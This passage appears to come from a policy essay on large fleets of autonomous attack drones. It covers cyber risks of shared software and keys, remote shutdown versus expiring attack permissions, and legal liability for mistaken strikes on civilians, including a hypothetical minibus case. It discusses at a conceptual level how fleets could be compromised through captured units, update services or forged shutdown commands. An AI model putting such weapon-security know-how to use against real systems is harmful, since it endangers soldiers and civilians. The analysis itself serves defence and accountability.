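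This is a sensible compromise, but price is a poor guide to which weapons belong in which group. A $100,000 missile that an operator aims at one vehicle can usually make only one mistake at a time. A $3,000 drone that selects its own targets may look cheap and narrow, but a force could launch 10,000 of them with the same fault. It would make more sense to base the amount of testing on what a weapon can attack without a person's approval and how many copies will run the same software.

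## Cyber security when thousands of weapons share software

If 10,000 drones run the same software, an enemy who finds a way into one has probably found a way into all of them. An intruder might only read information, such as where the drones are. It is more dangerous if the intruder changes information, because an altered map or target list could send the drones against the wrong people. The intruder could also stop the drones from working.

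Nobody has publicly documented an enemy taking over a whole fleet of autonomous weapons, so the evidence on this risk comes from security tests of large American weapons, the US Army's new command software and failures of civilian networks.

### How a fleet is exposed

A developer can keep 20 prototypes in a locked building, but a force that launches 1,000 drones a day will lose some to the enemy. If 1 per cent come down intact enough to study, the enemy gets about 300 a month and can take many of them apart. The United States reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed to make its LUCAS attack drone, which Steckler reports was flying in combat less than a year after its small manufacturer won the contract.

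A captured drone is most useful to an enemy if it contains secrets shared with other drones. One such secret is a cryptographic key, a number that a machine uses to encrypt messages or prove that it is genuine. If all 10,000 drones in a fleet have the same key, a unit can use replacements straight out of the crate, but one captured drone may expose the whole fleet's messages until somebody changes the key on the other 9,999.

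Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires protection against tampering and intrusion appropriate to the possible consequences of interference. An assessor considering a single $3,000 drone might decide that it needs very little protection, but the consequences could be much greater if its key gives access to the whole fleet.

Large orders also bring in more suppliers of chips, radios and code, and any of them can introduce a weakness, deliberately or by accident. Steckler writes that many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese-made motors, batteries and controllers. The controllers are the greatest security concern because they run code. Their Chinese origin doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with them, and Steckler discusses all these parts mainly as a supply problem. One manufacturer told reporters that American restrictions on Chinese components make drones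 100 times more expensive to build.

An intruder can also get in through a supplier that makes no part of the weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes the 2013 theft of 41 million customers' data from the American retailer Target. The attackers entered through a refrigeration and heating subcontractor, then reached the payment system because it was on the same network.

Engineers can update 20 prototypes by hand, but 10,000 drones need a service that distributes new software. An intruder who controls that service can reach every drone without capturing one. Units also install updates at different times, and drones in storage may miss them, so some drones keep flaws that engineers have already fixed elsewhere. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Some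 deployed weapons receive fixes only when they return to particular places.

### Security tests of American weapons

GAO found that nearly all the major weapons that went through Pentagon operational tests between 2012 and 2017 had security flaws that could make a mission fail. The testers mostly used simple tools. One team of two got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined enemy can spend months on an attack.

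Crews often failed to notice the intruders. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test, the warning correctly identified the intrusion, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When a third team forced a system to restart, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed anyway. Operators of a large drone fleet would have the same difficulty, since jamming and flat batteries bring down drones every day and losses from an attack could look ordinary.

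Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials blamed contractor error.

Some programme officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic, but GAO thought the tests were more likely to have missed flaws than exaggerated them. One test team had only 41 hours with a system, and another could not attack the contractor's network that the weapon used. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. The weapons were still in development, however, so their makers may have fixed some flaws before troops received them. The findings are also old, and they concern expensive weapons with many connections. Cheap drones give an intruder fewer ways in, but their makers probably spend less on securing them.

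GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that the Pentagon was doing more security testing. But contractors have to deliver only what their contracts require. Air Force Times' *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021) reported that three of the five programmes GAO examined had no cyber security requirements in their contracts at the time of award. Such an omission is harder to correct on 340,000 drones than on 20 prototypes.

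### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is software the US Army is developing to connect its soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. One of its uses is to run drone operations, though it is not itself a weapon. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

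On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carried a Reuters report on the memo, Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, so one stolen account could have exposed all of it. The system also kept no record of what users did.

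The prototype also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three more each had over 200 that still needed assessment. These counts do not measure how many ways an enemy could have broken in, because many flaws in code are harmless or hard to exploit. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

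Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in its platform, which did not answer the complaints about other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army rank the flaws and reduce the danger. The Army said it had addressed the flaws quickly, and dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes that they were found before the planned expansion to a full division.

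The memo and the replies could both be accurate. Prototypes have flaws, and Chiulli's job was to find them before thousands of soldiers depended on the system. But everyone who gave assurances had a stake in the programme.

Later accounts describe the remedies in more detail. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer as NGC2 moved from prototype to delivery, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said they scan and review every application before it enters the system, keep scanning it afterwards, and exclude vendors that fall short. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving strangely and automatically cut it off while investigators checked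 whether an intruder had got in.

Security measures also have to be usable in combat. An early version made soldiers type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders had the vendors change it to a single login. The single login is probably safer, because soldiers find ways around a login they can't use, but it also makes a captured tablet more useful to the enemy if its owner is still logged in.

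NGC2 is built around Anduril's Lattice, the software that the Navy's 30 stalled boats also relied on in May 2025. It is unclear how much code the two versions share, but a flaw in any shared code could affect both services.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1 per cent of all those in the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

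No attacker was involved. The update was a small file that defined the suspicious behaviour Falcon should look for. It referred to a 21st item in a list of only 20, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer. An automatic checker should have rejected the file, but a fault in the checker let it through.

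CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them one by one. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 10,000 drones would take 2,500 hours of work, or a full week for about 60 technicians.

CrowdStrike apologised and promised to do more testing, release such files in stages and give customers more control over when to install them. Customers could already delay new versions of the main program, but these small files had gone to everyone at once because they seemed routine. An armed force could easily make the same distinction, testing a new version of a drone's software for weeks but sending out a new list of enemy vehicles overnight.

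The comparison with weapons is limited because office computers are nearly always online, while many drones are in storage or out of contact. Any update, good or bad, would therefore spread more slowly through a drone fleet.

### One software version or five

Suppose a force has 10,000 drones, and each year an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any given software version and using it to disable every drone running that version. The force can run one version on all its drones or five versions on 2,000 drones each. The last column of the table assumes that half of each version's risk comes from a component that all five share. All the figures are illustrative.

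| | One version | Five unrelated versions | Five versions with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss from one flaw | 10,000 drones | 2,000 drones | 10,000 drones |
| Versions to test and patch | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of losing at least 2,000 drones in a year | 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 in a year | 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 5 per cent |
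| Average loss per year | 1,000 drones | 1,000 drones | 1,000 drones |

Using five versions makes partial losses about four times as common and a complete loss extremely rare, without reducing the average loss. Most commanders would accept that trade, because they could keep fighting with the remaining 8,000 drones. The trade is less attractive if the flaw makes drones attack the wrong people, because civilians would suffer more incidents and, on average, the same total harm.

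Five versions also take five times as much testing. If the force divides the same testers among them, each version gets a fifth of the testing and will probably have more flaws. If that doubled each version's yearly risk to 20 per cent, the average loss would double to 2,000 drones, although the chance of losing the whole fleet would still be only about 1 in 3,000.

Shared code removes most of the benefit of buying five versions. Five manufacturers may use the same operating system, radio chip or image-recognition program. A common interface may help coordination, but it gives all five versions another shared part. If half the risk lies in shared code, the chance of losing every drone rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20. The force has then paid for five versions only to halve the 1 in 10 risk of using one. Having five versions also makes repairs slower. If testers need 30 days to check a fix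 on each version and work on one at a time, the last 2,000 drones wait five months.

Buying from five companies is therefore little guarantee that the weapons run different software. A buyer needs a list of every component in each version, called a bill of materials, to see which components the versions share and which versions a newly discovered flaw affects. Maintaining two versions with different radios and recognition software may be better than maintaining five that share most of their components.

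### Signed updates, separate keys and limits on each drone

A digital signature lets a drone check where an update came from. The maker signs the update with a private key, and each drone uses the matching public key to check the signature. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone can't use it to forge an update.

Signatures do not protect against a bad update from the real maker, such as the file CrowdStrike sent out. In 2020 intruders hid code in a product of the American software company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. A second signature, which the military would add only after its own tests, would make it harder for such an update to reach weapons. It would also be one way to enforce the June 2026 presidential memorandum's ban on companies altering military AI without approval.

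Releasing updates in stages limits how many drones an accidental fault reaches, but hostile code can stay inactive until the whole fleet has installed it. Staging also leaves most drones exposed for longer when the update is an urgent security fix. A force could reasonably wait weeks before giving every drone a new function, but only hours before fixing a vulnerability that an enemy is already exploiting.

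If each drone has its own key, a captured drone puts only its own messages at risk, and the coordinating software can stop trusting it. But somebody then has to issue and cancel keys for perhaps 1,000 replacement drones a day. Drones in a swarm need a shared key to communicate with one another, but it can expire after each mission. If 50 drones share a key for three hours, capturing one exposes at most those 50 until the key expires.

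Designers can also limit what a compromised drone can do. A drone needs to report what its sensors detect, but it doesn't need permission to assign targets to other drones or change their software. Limits on where and how many times a drone can attack are more secure in a separate component that the drone's main software cannot rewrite. These restrictions work only if engineers build them properly. GAO describes a weapon system that gave users and administrators different powers but left its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password. Attackers can also combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one.

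Automatic quarantine, which the Army tried with NGC2, contains an intruder quickly. But an enemy might learn to trigger it and make the system cut off a healthy application during a battle.

### Remote shutdown and lost contact

The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive includes, require engineers to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For a large fleet, the obvious method is a remote shutdown command. If 1,000 drones start mistaking buses for troop carriers, one officer can stop them within seconds without knowing what went wrong. But an enemy who obtains the command can disarm the entire force just before an attack.

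A similar attack hit a satellite network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Attackers got into the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT service and disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. According to Viasat, they used legitimate management commands, so the modems executed them. The company had to ship tens of thousands of replacements. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

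A shutdown command also fails if the enemy jams the radio link. The alternative is a permission to attack that expires unless headquarters keeps renewing it. The two methods fail in opposite ways:

| | Shutdown command | Expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy jams the link | The drones keep attacking | The drones stop attacking when the permission runs out |
| An enemy forges the message | The drones stop when commanders need them | The drones continue after commanders want them to stop |

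Shorter permissions let headquarters stop the weapons sooner, but they also make the force easier to disable by jamming. Suppose the earlier force of 500 weapons, which together propose 1,000 targets an hour, now attacks without waiting for approval. If permissions last 30 minutes and expire at evenly spread times, the weapons will make about 250 more attacks after headquarters stops renewing them. With five-minute permissions they will make about 40, but an enemy can then stop the whole force from attacking by jamming it for only five minutes.

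When its permission expires, a drone can stop attacking and still fly home. The 2012 version of the directive required part of this safe state by barring an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost contact from choosing new targets for itself. The 2023 version has no separate rule on lost contact, so officials could approve a weapon that starts selecting its own targets when its link fails.

Commanders can reduce the danger of a stolen shutdown code by dividing the fleet into groups with different codes. If 10,000 drones are split into 20 equal groups, an attacker with one stolen code can stop only 500. This protection disappears if a single computer stores all 20 codes so that an officer can stop every drone at once. Requiring two people to confirm a fleet-wide shutdown would help, but it would also delay the shutdown while faulty drones continue to attack.

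How readily a weapon should stop depends on its task. For drones hunting vehicles near a town, a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken attack, so it makes sense to use permissions that expire quickly and to make shutdown easy. For guns protecting a ship from incoming missiles, a false shutdown could kill the crew, so probably only the people on board should be able to shut them down.

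## Legal responsibility for harm done by a fleet

Suppose an army installs new recognition software on a fleet of 10,000 drones. A week later, an operator approves an attack on a column of twelve military trucks. The column scatters before the drones arrive, and one drone follows a minibus into a village. It destroys the minibus, which the operator never saw, and kills a family of four.

Liability depends little on whether the drone still counted as semi-autonomous at that point, which specialists would dispute. The state may be responsible under international law. Prosecutors may charge the people involved, or their superiors under the doctrine of command responsibility. The victims' relatives may sue the company that made the drone. Each route requires different proof, and all could fail.

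### State responsibility

A state is responsible when its conduct breaches an international obligation. Nobody has to prove that an individual committed a crime.

The attack should be easy to attribute to the state, because its soldiers launched the drone. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. According to Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, both the protocol and the 1907 Hague Convention require a party that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that attribution becomes difficult when a weapon acts unpredictably without specific human direction. This seems doubtful, since a state also answers for soldiers who disobey orders. The legal scholar Pacholska argues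 that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility.

A breach is harder to prove. *'Killer Pays'* (Mauri, 2024) considers mistaken attacks under three duties in Additional Protocol I. Distinction requires forces to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to check that a target is military.

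International bodies have generally not treated an attack on civilians as unlawful if the attackers made an honest and reasonable mistake. A claims commission attributed bombing damage in Eritrea to regrettable errors and found Ethiopia not responsible for it. In 1999 a NATO pilot fired twice at a Serbian railway bridge and hit a passenger train both times, and a review committee advised against a criminal investigation of the pilot. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, including seven children, the Pentagon called it an "honest mistake".

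Whether the state is responsible in the minibus case therefore depends on what the army did before the attack. If testers had seen the new software confuse minibuses with trucks and the army installed it anyway, the army failed to take feasible precautions and the state is responsible. If the army tested the software thoroughly and nobody could reasonably have found the fault, there may be no breach. Mauri calls this case a "false positive" and thinks it is the only one in which existing law leaves a real gap.

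Even if there was a breach, the relatives may have no court that will hear their claim. State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another country's military acts, so the relatives would usually need their own government to take up the case.

### Individual criminal liability

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove both what that person did and their state of mind. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that criminal responsibility requires intent, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), in addition to helping to cause the deaths.

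Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, accepts it for crimes that a person must commit "willfully". Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, write that war crimes typically require purpose or knowledge. The difference could decide the case of an official who releases software with a known fault, hoping it will cause no harm. It doesn't affect the operator, who honestly believed the drone would attack trucks.

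The most likely defendant is therefore someone who knew that the software attacked civilian vehicles and released it anyway. Scharf and Bazzy would have such people charged as accessories for knowingly relying on AI in a way that made unlawful attacks more likely. An engineer who made an ordinary coding error would not be guilty of a war crime. Armed forces can also punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. American military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

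Using AI to find a target does not shield people from legal responsibility for civilian deaths they expected. In late 2023 Israeli forces used an experimental AI tool to locate a senior Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from his phone calls. According to Scharf and Bazzy, commanders approved the strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. The commanders decided that Biari's death justified the expected harm, and a court could judge that decision without having to understand the software that estimated his location.

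### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to control their subordinates. A prosecutor has to prove that the commander had effective control over people who committed crimes, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) treats causality as a further element.

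"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it could apply to a commander who ignored poor test results. But a commander is liable under it only if a subordinate committed a crime. In the minibus case the operator made an honest mistake, and a drone cannot commit a crime, so there was no crime to prevent or punish even if the commander was careless.

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to solve this by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a way to halt it. People, not the software, would face punishment. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, purchasing officers and operators as commanders of the parts they control. They developed the proposal mainly for software that recommends targets,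 but the minibus case raises the same problem.

The proposal faces two legal obstacles. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, forbids judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and calling a drone a subordinate looks very much like an analogy. A software developer also lacks effective control in the usual sense, because they can't call off an attack. The Lieber Institute's article argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons, but also that it could apply to commanders who deploy weapons with serious, foreseeable defects. The second claim probably requires the kind of change Scharf and Bazzy propose.

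Human Rights Watch points out that a commander may be unable to stop a robot that acts too fast or has lost contact. This is true of the drone that attacked the minibus, but the commander could still ground the other 9,999 drones after learning of the attack. In a large fleet, a commander's failure to act after the first mistake may be easier to prove than any failure before it.

### The maker's civil liability

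In an ordinary product case, the relatives would have to prove that the drone was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, or that the company was careless. They would not have to prove intent. A large fleet may help them, because a fault that appears in ten drones with the same software is easier to prove than one that appears once.

American courts, however, give military suppliers strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence may be weaker for recognition software, because nobody specifies exactly how a neural network should tell a minibus from a truck.

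The company would probably still win because the deaths occurred in combat. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued both the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both.

| Kind of responsibility | What somebody has to prove | Likely result in the minibus case |
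|---|---|---|
| The state's | The state's conduct breached an international obligation | Responsible if the army skipped feasible checks; perhaps not if the mistake was honest and reasonable |
| Individual criminal liability | A person committed a crime with intent or knowledge, or possibly recklessness | None for the operator; possible for someone who knowingly released faulty software |
| Command responsibility | A commander failed to control subordinates who committed crimes, and knew or should have known | None, unless a subordinate committed a crime |
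| The maker's civil liability | A defect or carelessness caused the harm | The relatives might prove a defect, but an American court would probably dismiss the claim |

### Many hands and the nearest operator

The operator approved the trucks, but other people retrained the software, chose its test images, decided that the update did not need another senior review, and sent the drones to an area with villages. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, meaning that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He wanted each official to answer for what they contributed and could have foreseen, and he rejected blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

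Thompson's approach works well if one person made a serious error, but it yields much less blame if seven people each made a small and defensible one. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that mistaken attacks are likely to come from a series of linked human and machine errors, so accountability should cover the whole system. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* similarly considers the decision to launch a weapon alongside all the decisions that led to it.

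In practice the operator may take the blame for everyone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator in the minibus case is especially exposed because a log records their name beside the approval, but may not record that they had a minute to assess twelve trucks and no way to follow them afterwards.

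A larger fleet makes shared causes of harm harder to see. Suppose ten drones in ten different units attack civilian vehicles because of the same update. Ten investigators could each correctly find that the local operator made an honest mistake. Unless somebody compares the cases, nobody will notice that all ten drones were running the same software or question the person who released it.

### Ten expected mistakes

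If a drone attacks a civilian vehicle by mistake in 0.1 per cent of launches, a trial of 20 launches has a 2 per cent chance of such a mistake. In 10,000 launches, the expected number of mistakes is ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000, assuming the launches are independent. An official who knows the error rate can honestly expect the trial to go well when approving it, but can be practically certain when approving the 10,000 launches that civilians will die by mistake.

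However, officials often don't know the drone's error rate. If it makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials, they still can't rule out ten mistakes in 10,000 uses. If it makes three mistakes in those trials, they should expect about ten.

Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that the ten mistaken attacks meet this test. But the crime of attacking civilians also requires someone to direct an attack against them, and the official wants the drones to destroy trucks. A transport minister who raises a speed limit can also predict extra deaths, but this isn't treated as murder. The comparison is imperfect because drivers benefit from faster roads, while the family in the minibus gained nothing from the drones. Still, if predicting deaths statistically counted as intending them, almost any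 large air campaign with human pilots would be criminal.

The three duties in Additional Protocol I give a more useful answer. For distinction, the average error rate can be misleading. If civilian vehicles are near the target in only 100 of the 10,000 launches, and the drones attack them in one in ten of those cases, the error rate across all launches is 0.1 per cent. That sounds very accurate, but a weapon that attacks a civilian vehicle on every tenth encounter is not fit for use on a road with traffic. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that targeting software can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. A large fleet is likely to operate in more kinds of terrain than its testers tried.

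Proportionality changes little with scale. Lawyers usually apply it to one attack at a time and count the bystanders near a military target. It is less clear whether they should also count attacks on the wrong target. If they should, and one launch in 1,000 mistakenly kills four people, the expected toll is 0.004 deaths per launch, or 40 deaths in 10,000 launches. The expected military advantage grows in the same proportion, so using a fleet is no less proportionate than using a single drone.

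The duty to take feasible precautions demands more as the fleet grows. Suppose that $1 million of extra testing and engineering would halve the error rate. Over 20 launches, that would prevent an average of 0.01 mistaken attacks, and few people would call the expense feasible. Over 10,000 launches, it would prevent five and probably save 20 lives, at a cost of $100 a launch. The army can copy improved software to every drone, so with a large fleet it would find it much harder to argue that the improvement was too expensive.

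Officials who approve a fleet are therefore not war criminals merely because they can predict some mistakes. They are at fault if they pass up an affordable remedy, and they may be criminally liable if they conceal or ignore a specific fault that they know will lead to attacks on civilians. At 1,000 launches a day, the fleet would make about one mistaken attack a day. A commander could reasonably see the first as bad luck, but after ten such attacks with the same software version, continuing without an investigation would be hard to defend.

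### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think autonomous weapons create a problem that better investigations cannot solve. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and operator may be unable to do either.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that programmers cannot foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will choose, that commanders do not control the choice, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine. He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

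Sparrow's argument does not fit the minibus case well, because the drone's software was not learning in flight. Engineers retrained it, testers examined it and an official released it, so people could have found and corrected the fault. The argument would be stronger against AI agents that store memories and change their behaviour after testing.

Several legal scholars reject the idea of a gap. The chapter *Accountability* in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* disputes the claim that autonomy would deprive the law of force. Mauri thinks the argument would also apply to ordinary weapons, because honest mistakes with them leave nobody liable either, and that governments could fill the gap with new rules. Crootof agrees that some serious violations will happen without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, but says nobody should face criminal punishment for them. This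 seems right, because convicting an operator who did nothing wrong would close the gap by creating a moral crumple zone.

Governments tend to reply that people are already accountable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that American negotiators say responsibility remains with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional text from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". These statements rule out blaming the drone, but they don't help a court choose among the hundreds of people who designed, approved or operated it, or ensure that the victims' relatives receive anything.

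President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, makes accountability one of four pillars of policy. It keeps commanders and agency heads responsible "at every level of command" for obligations that forbid using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. This responsibility doesn't expressly cover foreign civilians killed by a weapon. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce in court.

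Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum's accountability language strong but its enforcement weak, because the memorandum sets up no dedicated oversight or reporting. The journal's summary describes commanders as "personally accountable", but the memorandum does not use the word "personally". The revised weapons directive may give more detail about who is responsible for a mistaken attack.

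### Compensation without proof of a crime

A tort is a civil wrong for which somebody has to pay, even if they committed no crime. Crootof's 2016 article proposes "war torts", which would make states pay when their autonomous weapons seriously violate the laws of war, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* compares this proposal to the development of modern tort law, which dangerous new machines encouraged during the Industrial Revolution.

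Crootof has since broadened the proposal. A 2022 article, also titled *War Torts*, proposes requiring states to pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war, whatever the weapon. This would cover the minibus case even if the army had taken every precaution. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) argues that a general scheme would be better than a separate institution after each conflict, like the proposed claims commission for Ukraine. Such institutions have limited jurisdiction and tend to help victims who have political support.

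Ronen's *Avoid or compensate?* explains that victims of lawful attacks currently bear their own losses. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments without admitting fault. In 1996, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed in its 1988 attack on an airliner, and it has made smaller payments after other strikes. Because these payments are voluntary, a government can pay one family and refuse another.

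Mauri proposes a treaty modelled on the 1972 convention on damage from space objects. Under that convention, a state that launches a satellite has to pay for damage it causes on the ground, even without proof of fault. He calls the equivalent for weapons "killer pays", after the environmental principle that the polluter pays. A claims commission would accept cases directly from victims. The precedent is not very encouraging, though. When a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid only half of what Canada asked for and never expressly accepted liability.

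Compensation could also give states a financial reason to make their weapons safer. If ten mistaken attacks kill 40 people and the state owes $250,000 per death, it must pay $10 million, a third of the price of 10,000 drones at $3,000 each. Spending $1 million to halve the error rate would then save $5 million in compensation. At $5,000 per death, the state would owe only $200,000, and the same $1 million would save $100,000.

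Rich states might treat the payments as a licence to kill civilians. Mauri answers that the existing duties would still apply, so a state that skipped its precautions would break the law whether or not it paid. Ronen warns that liability without fault is likely to upset the balance of interests in the laws of war. For instance, a country defending its own towns might owe more than an invader fighting far from home. The most serious obstacle is that the states most likely to use these weapons first may well refuse to join, as Mauri admits.

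### Records an investigator would need

Even a compensation scheme without proof of fault would require evidence that a particular state's drone destroyed the minibus. Assigning blame takes much more.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and installation date | Whether other drones with the same version made the same mistake |
| Sensor data, with the software's label and confidence | What the drone detected, and whether the minibus resembled a truck |
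| Orders and limits loaded before launch | Whether the commander had allowed attacks in the village |
| The approval screen, the time spent on it and the other proposals waiting | Whether the operator had a fair chance to judge the target |
| Test results and earlier fault reports | Who knew about the problem, and when |
| State of the radio link | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack |

Some of these records should already exist. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires teams that use AI in development to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The instruction does not specifically cover what a drone records in combat.

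Sensor data is the hardest to preserve, because the drone destroys itself. It could send a last picture before impact, but a 100-kilobyte image takes 100 seconds over a link that carries 8 kilobits a second, and under jamming it may never arrive. One partial solution is to store images from nearby drones. Another is to keep a working copy of every software version, so investigators can test it on similar minibuses and measure how often it labels them as trucks.

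Investigators may be able to prove from a log that the software labelled the minibus a truck, but not explain why. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that people may be unable to interpret or audit an AI model's decisions with high confidence. For legal purposes, though, the reason for the error may matter less than whether testers had seen it before. Secrecy could be a bigger obstacle, because the Lieber Institute's article on accountability warns that a system's design and training data may be classified.

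### Investigating hundreds of cases

A fleet that launches 1,000 drones a day and makes one mistaken attack per 1,000 launches produces 365 cases to investigate a year. If each inquiry occupies three people for four weeks, the army needs about 95 full-time investigators. It needs more if it also has to investigate many reports that turn out to be wrong.

Grouping cases by software version would reduce the work. If ten technical teams each spent 60 person-weeks on a suspected common fault, and a local inquiry into each attack took only three person-weeks, the number of investigators needed would fall to about 37. Local inquiries would still be necessary because the same faulty software could be involved in one attack that an operator had no chance to prevent and another that an operator approved carelessly.

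All these figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an army could handle the number of cases. At $3,000 each, 365,000 drones cost about $1.1 billion a year, and an army that can spend that much can also afford 95 investigators. It may have less incentive to hire them when each strike kills only a few people. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. A strike on a minibus carrying four people would attract far less attention, even if the fleet destroyed another minibus the next day.

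The UN group's provisional text would require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting possible violations. Internal investigators can see classified records, but they work for the institution whose software may be at fault. They may also be unable to reach the site of an attack if it is behind enemy lines. In that case, the army's own records may be almost the only evidence of what its drone did.

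## Proposals to limit numbers, area and duration

The Red Cross, many governments and most campaigners want to limit how many attacks autonomous weapons can make, over what area and for how long. Unlike investigations and compensation, these limits would apply before people have died. Commanders can already set such limits before a launch, but an international rule would require them to. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding.

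### Russell's argument about scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks autonomous weapons are so dangerous because they can be used in large numbers. In *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh warned of cheap micro-robots that could "anonymously kill thousands". The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which Russell helped make, shows tiny drones that fly up to people's heads and set off an explosive.

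In a January 2018 article, Russell and other researchers wrote that because autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people" (quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). They called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy and concluded that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

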